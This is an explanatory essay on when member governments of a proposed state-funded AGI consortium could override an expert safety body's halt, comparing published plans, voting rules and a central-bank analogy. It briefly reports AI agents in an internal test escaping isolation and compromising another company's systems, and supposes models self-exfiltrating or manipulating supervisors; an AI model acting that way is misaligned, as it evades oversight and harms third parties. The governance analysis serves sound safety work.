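# When governments may override a safety halt in a state-funded AGI consortium

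## The power to halt and the power to override

A state-funded AGI consortium is a proposed organisation in which several governments jointly fund and oversee a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. The governments that fund the consortium and vote in it are its member states. Several plans add a safety body of technical experts who judge whether the work may continue. A halt is an order from that body to stop. The member states override a halt when they decide, under the consortium's own rules, to resume the work anyway.

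Nobody has built such a consortium, but several have been proposed. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single, highly secure facility and a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, proposes a club of nine founders led by the United States. It is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, address mid-sized economies and leave out both the United States and China. Their argument is largely about money. The United States controls roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, and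 they project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster of chips behind it more than $20 billion, which few countries could sustain alone.

The closest existing project to a state-funded AGI consortium is European, though it falls well short of a treaty to build AGI. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory that seven countries launched in Paris in early December 2026, with public computing time and 800 million euros of private commitments over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027 and aims to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers.

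### Why the designers want a safety body

States that pay for AGI mostly do so because they fear being left behind, and a bad test result doesn't remove that fear. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, plans for a purely American government project, but her worry also applies to a consortium. She argues that when testing is inconclusive, the people in charge may accept some risk of catastrophe rather than let an adversary overtake them, and the organisation's incentives will favour whoever gives the less cautious assessment. Experts whose only job is to judge technical safety are supposed to counter this pressure.

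She also draws on an old distinction from the regulation of hazardous chemicals, between estimating how dangerous something is, which takes technical skill, and deciding how much danger to accept, which takes a value judgement. Much of the disagreement about overrides arises because experts who order a halt have done both. They have a strong claim to make the estimate, but governments answer to the people who would bear the risk, and so have at least some claim to decide whether it is too high.

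Another reason to give somebody the power to halt the project appeals even to people who want it to move fast. If the project plans to pause, somebody must be able to call the pause. Forethought expects AI progress to accelerate sharply once AI can do AI research, and thinks that being able to pause during that stretch, even for a few months at a time, could be very valuable. It would accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for a developer with more control, including the ability to stop and start.

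### What a halt can stop

The earliest thing a halt can stop is a training run, the weeks or months in which a data centre full of chips produces a model. Hausenloy and colleagues argued that somebody must be able to abort a run, because a system might gain dangerous abilities quickly during training and an audit of the finished system would come too late. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that a model could copy itself off the project's machines or manipulate its supervisors before its training is complete. Pausing a single run is technically simple, she says, and most of the delay would come from getting permission. The developers lose time but can keep the partly trained model.

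A halt can also stop internal use, in which the project's own staff use a model, typically for further AI research, before outsiders get access. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop dangerous machines, describes a July 2026 incident during an internal OpenAI test run with reduced safeguards. Some 1,200 AI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet, where about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Because this happened during testing, a safety body with authority only over releases would have had no release to halt. Internal use is also harder to halt than a training run. Perez points out that when many agents act through many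 tools and cloud services, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

The last stage is release. A developer that sells access to a model can withdraw it later. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, one of which had reached the public three days earlier. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. But a halt on publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, works only if it comes before publication, because no order can recall copies that strangers have already downloaded.

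In the June episode, a government ordered the stop and a developer objected. But in a consortium, the experts order the stop, and the governments that fund the whole project, including the experts, object.

### Advising, approving, halting, overriding

Discussions of AI oversight tend to run four different powers together.

Governments never have to override an adviser, because they can simply decline the advice. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint for a joint laboratory from the European think tank CFG, proposes that independent experts make recommendations on scaling up models and that representatives of the member countries decide. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has long had a similar advisory role for nuclear weapons plants in the United States. The Department of Energy must respond to the board's recommendations but need not accept them.

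Hastings-Woodhouse places gates, where the project needs approval to continue, before a model's main training phase, after that phase, before internal use, and wherever a model is about to gain access to more systems, data or computing power. At each gate, the technical team presents a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the next step is safe, and a board of experts has to vote yes by more than a simple majority. If the team can't make the case, the project doesn't proceed. The drawback is that the board has control only at the gates, and trouble may well start between them.

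The power to halt applies to work already under way. Under the same plan, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once, much as a worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. The person who stopped it might have to justify the halt in writing within the hour, and keeping the run stopped would require the agreement of increasingly senior people, ending with the board. Work that needs a safety body's approval waits until the body acts, but work that the body can only halt continues unless it acts. A safety body that is short of staff, or from which the developers withhold information, is therefore much weaker if it can only halt work than if its approval is required.

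The safety body has a safety veto if its halts bind the project. Member states override that veto when they restart the work while the experts still object. It is not an override if the experts change their minds. Anthropic's models came back in stages, ending on July 1, after the company trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated way around their safeguards. This new evidence at least partly met the objection, and a safety body that lifts its own halt for such a reason has not been overridden. An override is also a lawful act under rules that every member accepted when it joined, so the term excludes a state leaving the consortium or seizing a data centre on its soil.

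Those rules have little precedent. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies when operation may resume.

### Three limits and an absolute veto

A charter that allows overrides can still make them difficult.

The rule for overriding a halt can require a supermajority, a voting threshold above one half, such as two thirds. Plans for consortia often use weighted voting, in which each state's vote counts in proportion to its share of the funding or equity. The smallest group of votes that can prevent a supermajority is called a blocking minority.

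A safety halt can take the form of a suspensive veto, which delays the work for a fixed time, after which the states may proceed if they still want to.

Or it can require published reasons, so that the states have to explain openly why they are setting the experts' judgement aside.

A charter may combine these. It may also provide for no override, which gives the safety body an absolute veto, and the work stays stopped until the experts lift the halt. The veto is absolute only under the rules, and governments that own the buildings and pay the electricity bill can still break them.

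### Nine states and a rival

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. In a consortium of nine states, one state holds 52% of the votes and the other eight hold 6% each. On day 0, the safety body halts a training run. A rival project that the consortium does not control is six months behind.

The number of states and the 52% come from Forethought's plan, which gives that share to the United States. The equal 6% shares are a simplification, since the plan reserves some equity for non-members and sells some to later joiners. A six-month gap between the consortium and its rival is plausible. In late 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that openly available models were between three months and more than six months behind the best closed ones. If the consortium stands still and the rival keeps its pace, the rival catches up around day 180.

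The example leaves open whether the safety body is right. On day 0 the nine governments would not know either.

### When nobody has the votes

Every voting rule needs a default outcome for when nobody gathers the votes to decide. Suppose the consortium's charter sets the threshold at two thirds of all votes. The drafters could write that work stays stopped unless two thirds vote to resume it, or that work resumes unless two thirds vote to keep it stopped. The table shows the result of each version for the nine states, assuming that every state not listed as wanting to resume votes to keep the run stopped.

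| States that want to resume | Their share of votes | Stopped unless two thirds vote to resume | Resumes unless two thirds vote to keep it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small states | 30% | Stopped | Stopped |
| All eight small states | 48% | Stopped | Resumes |
| The large state alone | 52% | Stopped | Resumes |
| The large state and two small ones | 64% | Stopped | Resumes |
| The large state and three small ones | 70% | Resumes | Resumes |

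If neither side reaches two thirds of the votes, the default applies, even when a majority opposes it. The large state and two allies together hold 64% of the votes. Under the first version they can't restart the run, and under the second they couldn't keep it stopped if they sided with the experts.

A simple majority would rarely produce this deadlock. When all nine states vote, the side with the large state always has at least 52%, so the default would matter only if that state abstained. Raising the threshold makes deadlock more common, so a supermajority protects whichever outcome the charter names as the default. Whether a two-thirds rule favours caution therefore depends on that default.

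An abstention is also in effect a vote for the default, because the threshold counts all votes, including those not cast. Abstaining may suit a minister who doesn't want to be on record as having restarted a run the experts called dangerous, or as having handed the lead to a rival. Under the first version, abstaining helps keep the run stopped, and under the second it helps the run restart.

Existing proposals for related problems differ on what happens when governments fail to act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lets a technical body make changes quickly, but the changes lapse after a set period unless an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, approves them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concerns devices that enforce rules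 on AI chips. When the current rules expire, a device can fall back on a stricter baseline set, so governments that fail to agree end up with tighter limits than before.

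## What published plans provide when governments and experts disagree

None of the published plans for an AGI consortium has a rule for overriding a safety halt. In three of the four, no experts have the power to order a halt, so governments would have nothing to override. The fourth includes a commitment to stop unsafe work but doesn't specify who could give the order.

Four of the seven plans describe a consortium. They are by Forethought, CFG, Abecassis and colleagues, and Hausenloy and colleagues. The other three don't describe a consortium but deal with the same conflict between governments and experts. Hastings-Woodhouse writes about a project run by one government. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional" treaty covering every large AI developer, public or private. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature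 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty for banning superintelligence rather than building it. It is the only one of the seven plans with an explicit override, which a single state can use.

| Plan | Who can stop the work | Who can restart it | Can governments override the experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Member states, by simple majority | Member states, by simple majority | No need, as experts have no veto |
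| CFG | Directors day to day, member states for major steps | The same | No need, as experts only advise |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated, but only after new evidence | Not stated |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Technical staff, the expert board or the president | The expert board, by supermajority | No such power described |
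| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes judge, governments enforce | Not stated | Not stated |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | A technical body, by tightening limits on training | Nobody, unless both the United States and China accept looser limits | Yes, either of those two states alone |

### A training run under Forethought's rules

Forethought proposes no safety body. The only expert committee in its draft treaty would decide, if necessary, whether the project had reached AGI. Member states vote on everything else, with votes in proportion to equity. A simple majority is enough unless the treaty lists the matter as a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes. Major decisions include choosing the company that will develop the AGI, constraining the values that the company trains into it, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

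Starting, continuing or pausing a training run is not on the list, so the United States could decide any of these with its 52%. In the nine-state example, suppose engineers at the contracted company conclude on day 0 that the run is dangerous. They can warn the governments, but the large state decides whether the run continues or stops, and the eight small states can't overrule it with their 48%.

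This follows from the plan's basic bargain, in which other countries get real influence over a fairly small number of decisions and the United States runs the project from day to day. Forethought argues in the introduction to its series on the subject that an international project can deliver most of its benefits this way. The precedent is Intelsat. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, also from Forethought, recounts that member states voted according to how much they used the satellites, and that Comsat, a company the US government had created for the purpose, managed the system for the first 15 years. But these rules treat continuing a training run that experts think dangerous as a routine decision, when it could be the most consequential choice an AGI project ever makes.

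Deployment gets more protection, because it requires two thirds of the votes. How much that helps depends on what "deploy" means, which the draft treaty doesn't define. If it includes internal use, a little over a third of the votes could prevent the project's own researchers from using a worrying model. If it means only release to outsiders, 52% of the votes would be enough to start using the model for AI research, the stage at which Forethought most wants to be able to pause.

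The draft treaty could include a safety veto in one place, the responsible scaling policy that the project would follow. States would adopt this policy by two thirds of the votes. AI companies use this name or similar ones for documents in which they commit in advance to stronger safeguards, or to a stop, once a model shows certain abilities. The states' policy could require a run to halt when a named group of experts finds a named danger.

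Someone must still judge whether a model has crossed the line set by such a policy, and Forethought doesn't say who. If the states decided by simple majority, the large state could rule that the model hadn't crossed it. Enforcing the project's agreements is also a major decision, so the United States could block any vote to enforce the policy against its wishes. Companies have also written exceptions into their own policies. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A consortium that copied this clause would have a kind of override that applied when a rival was catching up, as in the nine-state example.

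### Two thirds of which votes?

Under Forethought's plan, the United States holds 52% of the shares and the other eight founders together hold 15%. Another 10% is reserved for countries in good standing, which mainly means they have agreed not to train frontier models on their own. The project sells the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Companies and individuals receive profits but no votes.

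If every share counts towards the total, the nine founders together hold 67%, just above the two-thirds threshold of 66.7%. If the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes, each has just under 1.9%. When one of them dissents, the remaining founders, including the United States, hold about 65% and need votes from countries outside the founding group. Until those countries held enough votes to make up the difference, any one founder could block a deployment that all the others wanted.

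The result changes if the total excludes shares without votes. If companies buy all 23 shares on offer, 77 votes remain, and the United States holds 52 of them, or 67.5%. It can then take a major decision without allies. The same is true when the project starts, before it has sold any of the 23.

If other countries buy *s* of those 23 shares, the United States has 52 / (77 + *s*) of the votes. This falls below two thirds once *s* is more than 1, and the United States then needs at least one ally.

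Even that calculation assumes that the 10 reserved shares carry votes, and they may not. Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit members get beyond what non-members in good standing receive, which suggests that non-members get money but no vote. If so, the American share of the vote is 52 / (67 + *s*), and other countries would have to buy more than 11 shares before the United States lost its solo two-thirds majority.

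| Who holds votes | Total votes | US share | Does the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of all 100 shares | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Founders, plus countries that have bought all 23 | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Founders, plus countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

In Forethought's summary of the plan, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which makes these differences much less important. Six of the nine would have to agree, so the United States would need five other founders whatever its share of the votes, and any four founders could block the decision.

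The draft treaty text omits that second test and requires only two thirds of the votes. This is probably an oversight, because Forethought explains the higher threshold as a meaningful constraint on American power and describes the note as work in progress whose specifics are almost certainly off. Still, negotiators who started from the treaty text would begin with a consortium in which, on some ways of counting, one government alone could deploy a model or publish its weights.

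The founders' test also matters if this voting system is turned into an override rule. In the nine-state example, the large state and three small ones hold 70% of the votes, which is more than the required two thirds, but they are only four of the nine founders. To pass the founders' test, the large state needs the support of five small states, which brings the total to 82% of the votes. The eight small states together would pass the founders' test but fall short of two thirds of the votes.

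Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board of governors, which takes the decisions. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would probably fall below 1%. It would then have no seat on the board, even though its agreement as a founder matters.

### Experts who propose and governments that approve

CFG gives experts a much larger role, but no veto. Its joint laboratory would have two boards of independent experts, of which the Scaling and Deployment Board is closer to a safety body. Its members would advise on whether to scale up a research programme and who should get access to the resulting models, and would audit the laboratory's safety practices. The executive director would have no authority over them.

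A separate board of political representatives, one from each member country, would approve significant decisions about scaling and release. Each representative's vote could be weighted partly by how much their country had invested. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, but CFG does not specify the threshold.

Suppose the Scaling and Deployment Board thinks a training run has become dangerous. It can recommend a stop to the politicians and to the laboratory's directors. The directors take all internal decisions, and the executive director can overrule the other four, so the quickest way to stop the run is to persuade the executive director, who could also restart it the next morning. The politicians would normally see only quarterly reports and stay out of daily operations, though they could replace an executive director they disagreed with. CFG doesn't settle whether stopping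 a very large run is an operational matter for the executive director or a major scaling decision for the governments. In a dispute, both would have a reason to claim the decision.

Under the blueprint, politicians approve scaling decisions "proposed by" the Scaling and Deployment Board. On a strict reading, this gives the board's experts more power than the rest of the blueprint implies, because governments couldn't approve a larger model until the experts proposed one. The experts could therefore block the next step by declining to propose it, though they still couldn't halt a run already under way. CFG probably didn't intend this reading, since it elsewhere calls the board's recommendations advisory, but a drafter who wanted a modest safety veto could get one by keeping "proposed by" and deleting "advisory".

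The experts and the directors would also write a Safety and Security Framework, which would set stricter standards as models become more capable, and the governments would approve it. The Scaling and Deployment Board and the laboratory's security director would share responsibility for ensuring that daily work complied. Governments would find it harder to dismiss a halt based on a standard they had already approved than one based on the experts' general unease. But the blueprint does not let the experts suspend work that breaks the framework.

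CFG also expects its own rules to become inadequate. The other expert board would therefore draft a Responsible Governance Plan, which lists in advance the extra checks that apply once models reach certain capabilities. CFG argues that without such a plan, the laboratory would probably have to redesign its oversight under tremendous pressure. Its examples of extra checks are tighter security and more scrutiny of major releases, but the plan could also include a binding safety veto. Governments that refuse to give experts a veto over today's models might accept one that begins only when a model can, say, do most AI research by itself. They would have to agree to it early, because both the governments and the executive director must approve the plan.

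CFG proposes a power to suspend a member's voting rights, or expel the member, for serious breaches such as deliberately obstructing the laboratory's mission. In a dispute over a halt, the states that wanted to resume might accuse the states that sided with the experts of such obstruction. If a few of the accused states were suspended, the remaining votes might be enough to override the halt.

### An expert board with the last word

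Hastings-Woodhouse's plan comes closest to a real safety veto. An employee can ask to stop a training run, and a senior colleague carries out the request. That colleague has no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Unless somebody settles the concern at a lower level, the board alone decides whether to resume the run or extend the pause.

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan makes restarting deliberately hard. The technical team has to present a safety case, and she lists resuming training after a pause as a decision that might need a supermajority of the board, without saying how large. One of her models for the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. If a five-member board required a two-thirds vote, four members would have to support a restart, so two could block it. Under Forethought's rules, by contrast, a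 run continues unless a majority of the member states' votes goes against it.

In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the president can order a halt at any time without anyone's approval. This power is meant for dangers that engineers wouldn't notice, such as a diplomatic crisis with a country alarmed by American progress. But she describes no presidential power to restart a run that the board has stopped.

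That asymmetry would also work well in a consortium. Any member government could have the right to call a halt, for instance if its intelligence service learned of a planned theft, but only the experts could lift one. The drawback is more false alarms, since any of the nine governments could raise one. Hastings-Woodhouse has a similar worry about staff, some of whom might sabotage the project under the guise of safety. Her fallback is to let employees request a pause, which the project's compliance or risk team must review within a short time.

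She tries to keep the board out of politics by limiting it to technical safety. Others would decide how to use AI for strategic purposes and whether to negotiate with an adversary after a pause. She concedes that there is no clear line between safety and strategy, because board members who fear that a rival is catching up may accept more risk without meaning to. The board's appointed experts would also set the levels of risk that the project can tolerate, a value judgement that governments have the best claim to make. In an international version, governments could set the tolerable risk before training starts, and experts could decide whether a particular run exceeds it. A halt would then enforce the governments' own earlier decision, and governments that wanted to override it would have to admit that they had changed their minds about how much risk to tolerate.

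Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests what a government can do if it can't restart the work and fears losing its lead. In her plan for a lasting American pause, the United States tells China that it has stopped, ideally shares evidence of the dangerous capabilities that China can verify, and opens talks on a treaty. China might doubt the evidence or keep going, but the plan gives the government a way to respond to its rival other than overruling the board.

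### Stopping without saying who decides

In October 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a consortium that would start with models about the size of GPT-4, which was then among the largest. It would build more capable models only after finding designs it could prove safe. If it couldn't prove a system safe, it would stop building until there was new evidence or a breakthrough.

This is the clearest condition for a restart in any of the consortium plans. If taken literally, it leaves no room for an override, because a government's desire to restart doesn't count as evidence. But somebody has to decide whether a proof is good enough or whether a new result counts as a breakthrough, and Hausenloy and colleagues name no board and propose no voting rule for this. They also say they are leaving aside the legislative details and political feasibility of the ban on which the consortium depends.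 If scientists and governments disagreed about the evidence, whoever controlled the facility would decide.

The ban makes a disagreement less likely, because the rival in the nine-state example would be breaking the law in any country that had signed up, and governments would have less reason to rush without a legal competitor. But that is a lot to assume, and most later plans don't assume it.

Abecassis and colleagues have two rivals in mind, the United States and China. They ask for quick, light governance without the slow consensus procedures of some earlier multinational projects. Member states would oversee the partnership, and appointed leaders would have the autonomy to run it. They include no safety body, halt procedure or voting threshold, and they say they don't want to pre-empt the founding states' choices.

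It is hard to tell whether such a partnership would stop a run in a dispute. Autonomous leaders could act quickly, either to stop the run on their scientists' advice or to ignore that advice. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership doesn't need to lead the field to be worth having, which makes a pause of a few months easier to accept. But they also argue that latecomers to AI development risk lasting weakness, which makes a pause harder to accept. They treat responsible development as a goal and as a way to recruit leading researchers. Some of those researchers might leave if governments ignored a warning, and that possibility would give the scientists some leverage without a formal veto.

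### Safety institutes and the governments behind them

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose relies on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would choose a threshold, measured mainly by the computation used in training, and examine every model above it during development. A developer would have to convince them that its model posed no unacceptable risk. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the states that signed the treaty would have to make sure that development paused.

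Several earlier proposals exempt an international laboratory from such limits. Scholefield and colleagues reject that exemption, so a consortium would answer to outside experts as well as any safety body of its own.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty in which the institutes make the findings and states are ultimately responsible for enforcement, including of any pause. States have no right to reject an institute's finding, so a government that did nothing would be breaking the treaty rather than overriding a halt under its rules. The proposal also has no procedure for restarting work. Presumably work resumes once the institutes are satisfied, but they might not all be satisfied at the same time.

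Disagreement between national institutes would be a practical problem for a consortium of nine states, several of which have their own. Scholefield and colleagues cite other researchers who expect that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models built in its own country, so institutes will have to accept each other's results. If so, the institute of the country hosting the training run would usually make the crucial finding. Forethought's plan puts half of the computing capacity in the United States. If the British institute judged a model too dangerous and the American one didn't, the proposed treaty would provide no rule for deciding between them.

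Some of the older proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review set a fixed limit on the size of training runs instead of relying on expert judgement. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, for example, would reserve training runs above 10²³ operations for a joint laboratory and prohibit all runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Nobody has to call a halt under such a rule, and governments can't easily argue about whether a run has crossed the limit. But the size of a training run is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is, and each year better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations. Somebody has to keep revising the limit, so experts and governments end up arguing about where to set it.

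### A veto for either superpower

The draft superintelligence treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a technical body proposes changes to this limit as the technology develops. The United States and China, which oversee this body through the Executive Council, can each veto its decisions. Either government can therefore override the experts alone, and the article on voting does not require it to give a reason.

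Either state can undo a new restriction alone, which seems a remarkably easy override for a plan meant to prevent superintelligence, but loosening the original ban requires both states to agree. Suppose the technical body lowers the limit because new algorithms have made smaller runs dangerous. If either state vetoes the change, or lets an emergency version lapse after thirty days, the old limit of 10²⁴ applies again. If one state wants to raise the limit above 10²⁴, the other can refuse, and the prohibition stands.

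The plan keeps the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, and gives the seats to the two states whose cooperation matters most. A consortium that adopted the veto without the underlying ban would have a much weaker safeguard. If each of the nine founders could veto a halt, the experts would need all nine governments to accept every halt, so the government least willing to stop would decide the outcome.

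### Amending the charter or replacing the experts

Governments can lawfully get round even a strong safety veto, for example by amending the charter that contains it. Forethought's draft treaty allows amendment by two thirds of the votes. If negotiators added an absolute veto for a safety body but left the amendment clause unchanged, two thirds of the votes could delete the veto, and the run could restart. To make the veto stronger than a two-thirds override, the charter would have to require more votes to amend it, perhaps all of them, or delay the amendment's effect until after the current dispute.

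Hastings-Woodhouse's domestic board has the same weakness. It gets its authority from an act of Congress, and Congress can take that authority away by passing another act. That would be slow and public, and the president couldn't do it alone. A consortium has no legislature, so if its designers want changes to be slow, they have to write that into the amendment clause.

Governments can also change who the experts are. In CFG's blueprint, the political board could appoint members of the Scaling and Deployment Board to staggered terms, so a government that wanted more compliant experts would have to wait through several rounds of appointments. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying American nuclear regulators, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. On the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, no more than three of the five members may belong to the same party. Neither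 plan has rules on when governments may dismiss an expert before their term ends.

The draft superintelligence treaty lets its Executive Council recall the head of the technical body, who serves a four-year term that can be renewed once. The council acts by consensus, so neither the United States nor China could remove the head without the other's agreement.

Forethought's rules would give no such protection, because their list of major decisions does not include appointing and dismissing officials. If negotiators added a safety body to that treaty and changed nothing else, the United States could use its 52% of the votes to dismiss every member and appoint experts willing to lift the halt. It could do this even if an override required the consent of all nine states.

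## What an override should cost

If member states can easily override a halt, it is little more than advice, because governments will lift it whenever they disagree with the experts. But if overriding is nearly impossible, the consortium has to accept every halt that the experts get wrong. They will get some wrong, because tests can give false results and a model can look more dangerous than it is.

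The override cost is what member states lose by overriding under the rules, whether in time, votes, reputation or political trouble. It should be high enough to protect sound halts and low enough to let governments lift mistaken ones. Nobody can reliably tell the two apart on day 0, so the best a charter can do is set the cost high enough that governments override only when they care a great deal. Economists have studied much the same problem in central banks since the 1980s.

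### A central bank that the government can overrule

Governments want low inflation, but they are always tempted to create a little more than people expect, because surprise inflation briefly raises output. People come to expect this and set wages accordingly, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra output. In 1985, the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This lowers average inflation, but after a bad shock the banker does too little to support output.

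Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model keeps Rogoff's central banker, who is strict on inflation, but lets the government overrule the bank at a cost. The government does better this way than with a fully independent bank, as Walsh explains in his textbook *Monetary Theory and Policy* (2017).

Costa (2021), in *Time Inconsistency in Monetary Policy*, an undergraduate thesis, writes out a simple version. The government tries to minimise society's loss, which is

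π² + *w*(*y* − *T*)²

Here π is inflation, *y* is output, *T* is the output that society would like, and *w* is the weight it puts on output relative to inflation. The bank minimises the same expression with a smaller weight, *v*, in place of *w*. Output is

*y* = *N* + *a*(π − *e*) + *s*

where *N* is the output the economy can sustain, which is below *T*. Expected inflation is *e*, the effect of surprise inflation on output is *a*, and *s* is a shock.

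The moves come in this order:

1. The government appoints a banker with weight *v* and fixes the cost of overruling the bank.
2. People form their expectations of inflation.
3. The shock hits, and both the bank and the government see how large it is.
4. The bank chooses a rate of inflation.
5. The government accepts the bank's choice, or pays the cost and sets inflation itself.

As an invented example, let *w* = 1, *v* = 1/3 and *a* = 1, and let *T* be 1.5% above *N*. A government in charge of monetary policy would produce average inflation of 1.5% with no gain in output, while the strict bank would produce 0.5%. Suppose that overruling the bank adds 2 to the government's loss. The table holds expected inflation at 0.5%.

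| Fall in output from the shock | Inflation the bank prefers | Inflation the government prefers | Government's gain from overruling a bank that doesn't bend | Inflation the bank sets if it bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 1% | 2% | 2 | 1% |
| 4% | 1.5% | 3% | 4.5 | 2% |
| 8% | 2.5% | 5% | 12.5 | 4% |

If the shock cuts output by 2% or less, the government doesn't gain enough to justify an override, and the bank sets the inflation rate it prefers. After a larger shock, the bank moves towards the government's choice until the gain from overruling it has fallen to 2, the cost of an override. When output falls by 8%, the bank sets inflation at 4%. The government would prefer 5%, but not by enough to justify an override. The bank would prefer lower inflation but accepts 4% to avoid the 5% that an override would bring. Its response to shocks therefore becomes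 steeper once they are large, which *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, describes as a non-linear rule.

In Lohmann's model, the bank accommodates the government in extreme conditions, so the government never has to overrule it. But in Walsh's summary, the government does overrule the bank after a big enough shock, although the bank responds more actively to large shocks to keep its independence for longer. In Costa's model, the bank never accommodates the government, so every large shock leads to an override.

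Evidence from central banks only partly supports the theory. Among industrialised countries, those with more independent central banks have had lower inflation. Rogoff's model also predicts that independence leads to larger swings in output, but Walsh reports that Alesina and Summers found no such link. Strict banks may make exceptions in serious cases, or strictness may do less harm than the model implies.

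### From inflation to safety halts

Governments in a consortium would face a similar temptation. Before a training run starts, they could easily agree to stop it if it became dangerous. Once the experts have halted it and a rival is catching up, the same governments may want to carry on. Appointing experts who are more cautious than the governments guards against this, as Rogoff's banker guards against inflation. It may also give rivals more reason to slow down, and engineers more reason to prepare a good safety case, if they don't expect the consortium to lift every inconvenient halt.

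The designers of a consortium would have to choose separately how cautious the experts should be and how much it should cost to overrule them. Economists have used "independence" for both. Eijffinger and Schaling (1995), in *The Ultimate Determinants of Central Bank Independence*, measure it by how strongly the banker dislikes inflation, while other work that builds on Lohmann measures it by the cost of overriding. In Costa's equations, a bank much stricter than society faces more overrides at any given cost. A consortium that picked unusually cautious experts would likewise need a higher override cost to protect their halts.

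Bending to avoid an override is mostly desirable in a central bank, because the government deliberately chose a banker who was too strict, both sides can see the shock, and half the extra inflation brings half the extra support for output. A safety body's halt, however, rests on a judgement about facts that the governments can't easily check. Its experts might think a model is too dangerous to train but announce that it needs only closer monitoring, because they expect governments to override anything stronger. The governments would then lose the information they set up the body to get.

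It would also be hard to notice, because years without an override might mean either that governments respected the experts or that the experts had stopped ordering halts that governments would dislike.

The biggest difference is that a government can reverse inflation. Bringing it down may take years and put people out of work, but the central bank can try again. In *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure*, Halac and Yared model a bank that extreme political pressure can push from low into high inflation for a time. The threat of high inflation helps keep the bank to its low-inflation policy, and the promise of returning to low inflation helps limit how bad the high-inflation period gets. After a catastrophe caused by AI, recovery may be impossible. A rule that performs well on average over many shocks could still be a terrible rule for a consortium if one of its errors is fatal.

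Governments that want to resume will argue that losing a race may be irreversible too. If the rival's lead would be permanent, a mistaken halt would do lasting harm, which weakens the case for making overrides very expensive.

### When states would override

A much simpler model captures the trade-off for a halt. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Member states override if

*L* − *pD* > *c*

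where *L* is what they lose from the halt, *p* is the probability they give to the danger, *D* is the damage if it happens, and *c* is the override cost. The left side is their gain from resuming. The model assumes that the halt would remove the danger completely.

Suppose *L* = 10, *p* = 0.02 and *D* = 200. The expected damage is 4, so the gain from resuming is 6, and an override cost of 8 is enough to preserve the halt. In a race, the states also lose their lead by halting. If that raises *L* to 20, the gain rises to 16, which exceeds the override cost, so they override even though the run is no less dangerous.

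The inequality also shows how sure governments must be that the experts are wrong. They override when *p* is below (*L* − *c*) / *D*.

| Override cost *c* | States override without a race (*L* = 10) if they put the danger below | States override in a race (*L* = 20) if they put the danger below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 8 | 1% | 6% |
| 12 | They never override | 4% |
| 20 | They never override | They never override |

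When there is no race and *c* = 8, governments can still lift a halt they think rests on a faulty test. When *c* = 12, they leave it in place even if they are certain the experts have made a mistake, because overriding would cost more than the halt does. An override cost above *L* therefore makes the halt an absolute veto in practice. A drafter who set *c* with a race in mind could easily create such a veto by accident for periods without a race.

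The model also suggests how large *c* should be. Governments tend to count the damage to their own citizens and ignore much of the damage to everyone else. If *D* is 200 for the member states but 600 for the whole world, they leave out 400, which at *p* = 0.02 is an expected damage of 8. An override cost of 8 makes them act as if they had counted it. But the drafters have to fix *c* years before anyone knows *p* or *D*, so at best it will be about right on average.

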